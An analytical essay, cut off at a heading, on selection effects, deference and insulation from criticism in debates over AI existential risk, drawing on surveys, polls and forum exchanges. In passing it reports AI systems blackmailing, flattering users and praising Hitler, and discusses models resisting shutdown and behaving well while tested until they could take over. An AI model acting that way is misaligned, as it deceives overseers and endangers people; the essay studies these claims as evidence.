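The economist Philip Trammell describes an argument filter in a blog post quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). The unconvinced drop out at each round of argument, until those who know every round are mostly believers. The process begins when someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, along with a first round of arguments for it. How strong the arguments seem to that person equals their true strength plus a random error that averages zero across many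 people. Anyone who finds the arguments too weak drops out. The others tell an advocate what still bothers them, the advocate replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

Only people who liked the early arguments hear the later ones, and some of them liked the early arguments by chance. Trammell expects that most people chosen at random would not be persuaded if they had to hear all the arguments.

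Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds, and 60 percent of those who hear each round accept it and go on to the next. Then 600 people hear the second round, 360 the third, 216 the fourth and 130 the fifth, which 78 accept. If 90 percent accept each round instead, 656 people hear the fifth and 590 accept it. In both cases, most insiders (the people who hear the last round) are convinced, 60 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second. But only 8 percent of the original 1,000 end up convinced in the first case, compared with 59 percent in the second. A visitor who talks only to insiders would badly underestimate this difference. To judge how persuasive the arguments are, the visitor needs to know how many people dropped out.

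The table adds two variations on the same arithmetic.

| Acceptance in each round | Rounds | Hear the last round | Accept it | Insiders convinced | All 1,000 convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 130 | 78 | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 5 | 656 | 590 | 90% | 59% |
| 90% | 20 | 135 | 122 | 90% | 12% |
| 90% for half the people, 30% for the rest | 5 | 332 | 296 | 89% | 30% |

If an argument has 20 steps and each one convinces 90% of the people who accepted the previous steps, only about 12% will accept the conclusion. A long argument therefore needs extremely strong steps to persuade most people.

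In the last row's scenario, people differ in temperament. Half of them tend to find this kind of argument persuasive and the other half don't, but overall 60 percent still accept the first round, as in the first row. By the fifth round, 328 of the 332 people still listening come from the receptive half. This group looks almost exactly like the insiders in the second row, although only about half as many of the people who started end up convinced as in that row.

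Trammell finds the position of the individual skeptic more disturbing. In the second row, 410 people reject the case, but they reject it at five different steps, and nine out of ten people who heard each step accepted it. A believer can truthfully tell any of these skeptics that almost everyone who heard the answer to her objection was satisfied by it. The believer will naturally conclude that skeptics are making elementary mistakes, and will be equally sure of this whether or not the claim is true.

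A weak argument early in the case can mean that later ones face fewer objections, because the people most inclined to object leave before they reach them. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. 1a3orn thinks belief systems with this structure tend to survive whether or not anyone intends it.

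This selection effect applies to any position that takes a long time to explain, including a skeptical one. Someone who has read ten essays on why language models can't really reason probably kept reading because they agreed with the first two.

### Which arguments get made

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, worries about who produces the arguments as well as who hears them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time building the case for AI risk, while no community has worked as hard on the case against it. Anyone who compares the two cases is therefore also comparing how much work went into each.

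One of Sempere's forecasting colleagues compares the debate to Christian apologetics, the defense of Christianity by argument. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists, so the apologists have an answer ready for every common objection, and even a fair-minded reader may feel that they are winning. Similarly, someone whose first reaction is that AI risk must be less than one in a million will probably not make a career of saying so. The colleague concedes that such people would probably give poor reasons if asked, but thinks their case might be much more competitive after years of work.

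Sempere has also heard committed advocates say that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the case and can be convinced only through individual conversations. In each conversation, the newcomer improvises an objection, and the advocate answers with replies that a whole community has refined. Sempere would prefer to collect all the evidence for and against and weigh it together.

There is some data on the religious half of the comparison. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) cites a survey in which 72.3 percent of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6 percent of other philosophers. If the arguments had persuaded them, many theists in the field should be converts. But in De Cruz's own survey of 139 philosophers of religion, only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. Across the whole sample, 17 people had moved from belief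 to nonbelief and 13 the other way.

So most of the theists seem to have held their belief before they entered the field, much as optimists about AI may be more likely to choose AI research. A large majority of specialists can accept a conclusion even if the arguments converted few of them. De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and anyone who had lost their faith and then left the field would not have qualified, so the results could understate the movement toward atheism. Asking AI safety researchers what they believed before they read the arguments would likewise help to distinguish selection from persuasion.

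### How much the filter proves

An argument filter can form around a true claim as easily as a false one. Sempere's colleague acknowledges that early supporters of an unpopular scientific theory would show the same pattern, and remembers that defenders of evolution once kept a similar stock of answers to creationists. Noosphere89 adds that in fields where a few people are far more able than the rest, a small group may be right long before others can follow its reasoning. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such a group from one that has fooled itself.

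Sempere puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 percent, and was arguing against estimates of 80 percent or more. Sempere also admits that they may have become unable to learn from other people's arguments about AI itself. This is a serious danger of reasoning about filters, because someone who discounts everything a group says based on how it formed could never discover that the group was right.

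Some people came to accept that AI is extremely risky because they found the critics' replies weak. Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, at first held back because a clever person can make a complicated argument for almost anything. Over four years, Raemon read the replies of critics such as the economist Robin Hanson and concluded that they had not understood or addressed the main points. Raemon has since seen better critics and thinks some of their points might affect what is best to do about AI, but none has convinced Raemon that AI is not extremely risky.

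Bad replies to a claim are some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than they appear. Critics who leave after the first round of debate never study the later arguments, so they would answer those badly even if the whole case were wrong. Noosphere89 similarly replied to Raemon that bad criticism should raise one's confidence, but that selection limits how much anyone can learn from the state of the argument. The better critics are more informative because they stayed long enough to understand the case and still rejected part of it.

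Defenders of the case also reply that plenty of counterarguments exist, but that they are shallower. Far more people have probably looked for reasons to dismiss AI risk than for reasons to believe in it, but most of them wanted to win a casual argument or write an opinion column. The defenders say that after decades of debate, all the important considerations are easy to find, and the thousandth new argument matters much less than the tenth. This is plausible for arguments that anyone could think of in an afternoon, but less so for a case that would take years of specialized work, the kind Sempere's colleague thinks is missing.

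That gap has narrowed. *Against doom and pause AI* is a critic's guide to the best writing against AI doom, including an essay by 1a3orn on why the arguments for doom seem undefeatable. Narayanan and Kapoor have also turned their view of AI as a normal technology into a sustained research project, so a newcomer can now find a developed alternative.

The simplest version of the filter has another weakness. If insiders still believe only because of chance errors in their judgment, one good new objection should change many of their minds. In the first row of the table, a sixth round like the others would lose 31 of the 78 remaining believers. Committed believers are rarely that easy to persuade. The version with two temperaments fits them better, since a sixth round would lose only about a tenth of its insiders.

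Research on people who believe conspiracy theories suggests that good objections have some effect on committed believers. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but much less when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Even when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, their belief fell by nearly half a standard deviation. Only 38 of the 1,328 people in the first study dropped out, so nearly everyone heard the objections to the end. The result may not carry over to people who work on AI risk, who have already heard the usual objections. Still, it counts in favor of a position if its supporters have heard good objections and kept their view.

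### Surveys and interviews with AI researchers

If the arguments are persuasive, researchers who know them should be more worried than those who don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for this link with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, which received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also wrote to PhD students, personal contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

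Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. While 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

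People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight," which means methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15 percent thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't know the term. But the link was generally weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

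The few safety researchers could have produced much of that correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also know the terms because they use them at work. If these roughly ten people scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, they could by themselves create a correlation of about −0.18.

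Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, better explanations should make researchers more concerned. Trammell's model predicts the same correlation, but with skepticism causing the unfamiliarity, because researchers who find the first argument silly have no reason to learn the vocabulary. A survey that measures skepticism and familiarity on the same day cannot show which came first.

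The most concerned respondents in the survey knew slightly less about machine learning, but it would be just as hasty for a skeptic to conclude that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty because, as Field acknowledges, people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field tried to separate cause from effect with a small experiment that randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

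Random assignment removes the filter of people choosing which argument they read. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Field takes the result as a sign that researchers' worldviews are hard to shift. It could also mean that under five minutes of reading is too little to change anyone's mind, or that the sample was too small to detect a change.

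Vael Gates came closer to the test that Trammell imagines, in which people chosen at random have to hear the arguments. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's site, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates explained the arguments that highly intelligent systems might not do exactly what their designers intended and that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and asked the researchers whether each argument seemed valid.

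Of the 95 researchers who gave a view on the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who gave a view on the second. Both rates are close to the 60 percent in the first row of the table. Of those who gave a view on both arguments, 44 percent accepted both. If they had judged each argument independently, the figure would have been about 35 percent. The overlap between the arguments explains some of the difference, but the difference is also consistent with some people being generally more receptive than others.

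These figures probably make the arguments look somewhat stronger than they were, because researchers who agreed and then changed their minds still counted as accepting. Accepting either argument is also a much weaker position than expecting a catastrophe. Even so, a majority of a nearly random group of AI researchers accepted each of the two main steps when someone explained it to them. This is hard to reconcile with either the idea that the case appeals only to a self-selected few or the idea that anyone who hears it will agree.

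Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were a little more likely to accept the arguments, which agrees with Field's result. Five to six months after being interviewed, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The effect may have been greater for newcomers, but Gates found it hard to tell. The participants reported their own beliefs to the person who had interviewed them.

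Sympathetic researchers also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37. Sempere's colleague had suggested that asking which side better-informed people lean toward would be more informative than asking which side has more answers, and this result favors the worried side. But it was one of many comparisons Gates made without correcting for their number, and a university's rank is weak evidence of how much its researchers know about AI risk.

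### Showing the public the arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the chance again. Their initial estimates had an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

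In the first poll, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the full arguments and illustrates these counterarguments. For example, it answers the worry that nobody understands how AI systems work inside by saying that people have long used biological products in technology without understanding their mechanisms. Of the 40 respondents whose changes AI Impacts reports for the version with counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling.

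The main poll of 500 people left the counterarguments out. Of those polled, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments, so adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the average change. This bears on Sempere's point because people who learn the case from its supporters are likely to meet a strong version of it with few objections, and even a sentence or two of objection may change their answer.

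The evidence for that reversal is thin. It comes from comparing a small early poll with later ones, not from randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries, but other details also changed between the polls. The evidence for the increase in the main poll is weaker still. About 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly once in 15 tries. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the counterargument's effect or might only show that people follow whichever side speaks last.

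The researchers also included a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. An argument from expert opinion did worst. Its example of the risk that experts see was 5 percent, and the same commenter suspected that people moved toward that number. Respondents also gave much lower estimates when they entered them with buttons than with other methods. Quick polls like this are weak evidence of how persuasive the case for AI risk is, because many respondents seem not to have followed the argument they were rating.

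In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, answered questions and counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

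Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from ranges, and the average midpoint rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

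| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One explanation is that people familiar with the arguments had already taken them into account, so the event gave them little reason to change their estimates. But if the arguments usually persuade people, those familiar with them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with the estimates, although it did in Field's survey. Afterward, the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the newcomers, because the newcomers had raised theirs.

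This could mean that newcomers overreact to a good speaker and react less strongly as they learn more. It could also reflect who attended. A newcomer who spends an evening hearing that AI will kill everyone is probably already worried, while people who know the subject may attend out of professional interest. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps language models understand human values. But only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the drop among experts is very weak evidence.

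The audience's median estimate was already around 50 percent before the talk, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5 percent. Some of the gap exists because that survey did not ask people to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. Attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody asked them again weeks later. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

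Kestin and Soares calculate that the rises and falls they observed are 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to raise estimates than if people were equally likely to move either way. This is good evidence that the event raised its audience's estimates, but it is not evidence about AI, since a skilled speaker could produce the same figure while arguing for a false view. It also does not show how a random audience would respond to the same talk, or how this audience would have responded to an equally skilled skeptic.

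A proper test of Trammell's prediction would randomly choose people with no stake in the question, pay them to hear every round of the argument, and present a case against AI risk prepared as carefully as the case for it. Half of them would hear the skeptical side last. Long structured debates between experts go deep enough, but most of the participants chose the subject long ago.

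## How do people who expect transformation insulate themselves from criticism?

Selection affects who joins the group of people who expect AI to transform the world. The group's habits then affect how much criticism members hear and how they interpret it. Some habits create an epistemic bubble, in which members don't hear critics, and others create an echo chamber by discrediting critics in advance. Company leaders who welcome the transformation and researchers who fear it share some of these habits.

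### Social pressure in the Bay Area

Several leading AI companies, and many of the people who worry most about them, are in or near San Francisco. Sempere noticed that people who move there often come to see AI as more dangerous, and suspects social pressure. In Sempere's account, local community leaders treat arguments for short timelines and high risk as the rational ones, so newcomers have a strong incentive to accept these arguments and think of more. Taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether or not they are true.

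Sempere felt this pressure over a question of method. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. This tends to give fairly low numbers. If six required steps each have an 80 percent chance, for example, the chance of all six is about 26 percent. Soares argued that the method is biased. Sempere wanted to give that argument some weight while allowing that a catastrophe might really require many separate things to go wrong. But the people around Sempere seemed to expect everyone to treat Soares's blog post as conclusive.

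This is one person's impression, and there are other explanations. People who move to the Bay Area to work on AI were probably worried already, and once there they meet researchers who know the newest systems well. Sempere also admits that the essay, written in January 2023, mostly reacts to a half-digested version of ideas from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds. Comparing people who narrowly won a fellowship in the Bay Area with people who narrowly missed one would provide much better evidence.

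Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, calls the beliefs of the industry's leaders the "San Francisco Consensus." In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he chose the name because "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway." Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an essay in which Schmidt observes that AI leaders argue publicly about extinction, regulation and open models, but that most of them share several premises, including that ever-larger models can keep driving rapid progress and that the revolution will come much sooner than people used to expect. According to Schmidt, many leaders expect superintelligence within two to five years. At Harvard in December 2025, he gave his own figure of four years for AI that improves itself and called for limits on it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could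 Think For Itself* (2025).

Outside that circle, agreement was much weaker. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* that many researchers saw the companies' claims as marketing. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

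The group Schmidt describes sounds like a bubble, although he clearly knows he is describing only his acquaintances. The pressure Sempere describes is closer to an echo chamber. If a community treats agreement as a sign of rationality, its members will trust people less for disagreeing.

### Deference to a few forecasters

Nobody can investigate every question personally, so most people who have a date in mind for AGI got it partly from someone else. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whose timelines they relied on most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the top two answers were their own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had built an influential forecasting model, each at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common answers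 were Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the work on *AI 2027*), Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

These five people do not amount to five independent opinions. The survey's organizers placed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a single cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. A standard formula shows how much this kind of overlap matters. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

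*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of additional forecasters can raise the figure above two. Someone who hears the same date from twenty people may feel that the matter is nearly settled, when in effect they have heard two opinions.

The survey may have missed some of the deference. One commenter suspected that many people who named less prominent forecasters were relying indirectly on the famous ones. Others thought respondents might exaggerate their independence, since the community admires people who work out their own views. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate on LessWrong, admitted that over the past few years, whoever they had talked to most recently had heavily influenced their timelines. But the survey was open to anyone, and its organizers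 doubted that the respondents were typical even of forum users.

Surveys of experts can hide the same overlap. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments for the Singularity and based his dates on surveys instead. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents in one survey came from conferences its creators ran. They think many of these respondents had probably absorbed Singularity thinking already, so the surveys made the old predictions look like new scientific evidence. They infer this from the respondents' link to the conferences and do not test it, but the number of respondents clearly overstates how many independent opinions Bostrom had.

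Forecasting models can share weak points too. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, warns that one model built on such data depends heavily on an assumption about how fast growth in task length will accelerate. There is little evidence about that rate, yet changing the assumption can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. If the assumption were wrong, everyone who had adopted the model's date would be wrong too.

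Some people who work on AI safety think their community overrates outside views, meaning opinions based on what other people think or on historical precedents. They argue that following a consensus feels safe, but only someone who understands the question can tell when the consensus is wrong. They have a point, but the wording effects in Grace and colleagues' survey suggest that people who work out a date on the spot give unstable answers. If everyone in the community did this, their opinions would be more independent but worse.

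People can instead keep deferring to others' timelines and say so. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests saying, for example, "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines," which lets listeners count Ajeya Cotra's judgment only once, however many people repeat it.

Deference mostly produces a bubble, because people hear fewer judgments but don't have to distrust anyone. The survey's comments did show a little distrust. One commenter was glad that few respondents relied on the big surveys of AI researchers, arguing that many of those researchers gave inconsistent answers and that forecasting is not their job. Anyone can check the first reason, and it is largely correct, so this distrust has some basis.

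### Claims that little could count against

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the predictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are hard to test before it is too late to matter. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and report that their critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a commercial interest in those critics being wrong. They also expect that AI systems will be able to resist human control in some circumstances, so they share much of their opponents' view of how powerful AI will become.

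Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of a theory that makes testable predictions. They ask for predictions about weaker systems, not to see a hostile superintelligence.

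Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for "alien" drives in an online appendix. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler," and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, flatter and admire Hitler, so these cases fit human-like drives better than alien ones. They add that, as of late 2025, millions of people used AI every day and rarely if ever caught it plotting to kill everyone.

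Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

The coworker comparison leaves out that a model, unlike a coworker, has been trained for months to look generous. S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage on LessWrong, also makes the good point that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both theories predict that current systems will not attempt a takeover, and the lack of attempts is not evidence for either theory over the other.

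This can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one view is true than if the other is. When the ratio is close to one, the observation should not change anyone's mind. The same reasoning limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim. Suppose someone gives their theory a 50 percent chance of being true, and thinks a certain kind of misbehavior has a 20 percent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Seeing the misbehavior should raise the theory's probability to 80 percent, and not seeing it should lower the probability to about 46 percent. A person can therefore consistently treat bad behavior as strong evidence and good behavior as weak evidence, but cannot count the bad behavior in the theory's favor and ignore the good behavior altogether.

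Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended arguments that do not rest on experiments. One wrote that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much more capable AI might think of it too. The same commenter complained that people dismiss researchers' demonstrations of such behavior as artificial. Another thought the dispute over alien drives was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. That argument is a good reason to worry about superintelligence, but it does not support the book's more specific claim about what training produces.

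The deeper disagreement is about whether we can learn anything about stronger systems from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is a gap between an AI that cannot kill us and one that can, and that safety methods tested before the gap must work the first time after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They compare the AI of that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They think people could observe and fix problems during this period, as they did with cars and planes.

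If there is such a period, it will provide evidence that both sides should agree in advance to accept. S.K. replies that advanced systems can probably detect when someone is testing them, so they might behave well until they could win. That is possible, but it means good behavior can never be strong evidence of good motives, and researchers would need another way to examine a model's motives. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty is a reason for lower confidence, and a stronger objection to near-certainty of extinction than to a 10 percent estimate such as Sempere's.

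This criticism reached the people it was aimed at. In January 2026, a forum member reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on a site whose users take AI risk seriously, and it received a score of +108. One commenter agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares should say more about empirical evidence. Another remarked that Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated this kind of objection years earlier. Having a reply ready is reasonable, but in an echo chamber people treat an objection as weaker because a respected figure predicted it.

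Some enthusiasts discredit their critics more openly. Andreessen calls people who fear AI naive or self-interested. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he explains the self-interest by saying that some chief executives would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. A reader who accepts this view can attribute any warning to naivety or self-interest before hearing it. Barnett and colleagues also call Yudkowsky and Soares's methods closer to theology than to science, but they do so after answering the pair's arguments, and they warn readers against dismissing the two as religious leaders.

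### Dates that move

When a predicted date approaches and nothing has happened, a forecaster can move the date. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post from December 2025, argues that people who expect AGI soon do this too easily. According to the post, Elon Musk has said every year since about 2018 that Tesla's cars were about a year away from full self-driving or something close to it. It also objects that *AI 2027* had become "AI 2029" and that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year.

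People can also protect a prediction by reinterpreting it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. He later said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then, when pressed, that it was true of many teams but not everywhere. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic by September 2026. That was a year late, and the figure covers only one company. There would have been less dispute about the prediction if Amodei had said from the start whose code he meant.

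The post concedes that changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and learning that AGI has not arrived yet is enough to move a date. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, which puts the median date about six and a half years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still about six and a half years away, so even a forecaster whose estimate was right has to predict a date one year later.

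In this example, each year of waiting accounts for one year of delay. The Metaculus forecast moved by three years, so the rest must have come from new evidence or from earlier overconfidence. Musk's record is harder to excuse, because if "about a year away" means an even chance within a year, a forecaster who was right about the odds would have only a 1 in 128 chance of missing seven times in a row.

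The direction of the changes also matters, because a forecaster who expects that the next revision will probably be to a later date should make it now. Repeated delays are therefore a sign of bias, but only if they continue. The post jokingly projects the three-year slippage forward to 2057 and calls this ridiculous in a footnote. In fact, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

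Commenters on the post offered a different defense, that work on AI safety never depended on AGI being likely soon. The post cites a survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. One commenter replied that most of those experts might still give it a 10 percent chance, enough to justify the work. This is sound reasoning about risk, but a 10 percent estimate is consistent with almost any disappointment, so it cannot defend people who said AGI was probably only a few years away. Another commenter objected that the money might do more good against other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, and that some proposals for controlling AI could do harm.

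The post's own prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because it says the AI bubble will pop in perhaps six months, perhaps three years, and that nobody can know when. It predicts that nobody will listen, but the first reply agreed that effective altruists were expecting AGI too soon, so such critics do get a hearing. Belief in transformative AI is protected because people rarely agree beforehand on how large a forecasting error would make them reconsider it.

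### Races that seem to confirm the forecast

Belief in AGI can also change how quickly it arrives. In 1993 Vinge gave competition as one of his reasons for expecting the Singularity, arguing that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini turn this into a criticism, saying that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Each competitor's spending produces progress, which persuades the others that the race is real.

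Company leaders sometimes describe their spending this way. Schmidt (2025), in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, writes that American AI companies are investing extraordinary sums in a technology that could shift the global balance of power. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argues that constant promises of AGI make the present course seem inevitable and so skew debates about AI's effects on society.

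Belief and money cannot make an impossible technology work, however, as centuries of alchemy showed. A race can affect when AGI arrives and who builds it, but not whether it is possible. If competition does bring AGI early, the people who forecast an early date will have been right, even if they helped cause it. The forecast misleads only when people treat the spending itself as evidence that AGI is near. The December 2025 post, which drew on every analyst report its writer could find, reported that even the optimists expected fairly ordinary products, like better office software and customer service. High share prices at that time were therefore weak evidence that investors expected AGI.

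Some people who expect superintelligence do not want to race toward it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued against a government-backed American push for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project (Fortune, 2025). They feared that it could backfire and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. The employees who asked in July 2026 for ways to slow automated AI development also took powerful AI seriously. People who believe in AGI thus have a motive to race only if they also believe that rivals will not stop.

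That second belief protects a company from criticism in a way that fits neither of Nguyen's categories. Schmidt said in the podcast interview that no government or single company could stop AI's development. Someone who believes this can listen to critics, trust them and agree that the work is dangerous, but still see no reason to stop. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic in roughly this position. Evidence that competitors would keep to an agreement might change their behavior, but new facts about the danger would not.

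### Dissent and self-criticism

People who expect transformation also criticize one another in public. In the LessWrong debate on short timelines, one participant argued that today's language models lack an ability that children have. On this view, a child mostly works out the concept of a chair independently and then attaches the word to it, while the models mainly copy. This is a much more basic disagreement than one over dates, because it challenges the assumption that current methods lead to AGI. The *AI 2027* forecasters have also publicly graded their own scenario. Kokotajlo, one of the people others deferred to most, suggested the survey that revealed the deference.

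People who expect transformation may listen to criticism from someone they already trust when they would not listen to the same criticism from an outsider. The December 2025 post gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who said that AI agents would not work well for about another decade. Many researchers had said similar things, but the author thinks people who expected AGI by around 2030 paid attention to Karpathy's remark because they already listened to him. If that is right, many of them had missed the earlier skeptics or had not taken them seriously.

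Outsiders are partly responsible for this insulation. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the loose arguments and private vocabulary of people who write about the long-term future of technology. Historians and social scientists could have tested those arguments but mostly dismissed the questions, especially when they came from the technology industry. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed in 2007 that most AI researchers, in universities and in industry, were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. People who took the subject seriously therefore had few people to discuss it with except each other.

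## How do skeptics insulate themselves from criticism?

The academics who dismissed transformationalists also heard less from them. Skeptics have no hub like the Bay Area, and many of them disagree with one another. But they share a few arguments that let someone decide what a result means before looking at it. Most of these arguments have a sound version, so it takes some care to tell when a skeptic is using one well.

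### "Stochastic parrots" and autocomplete

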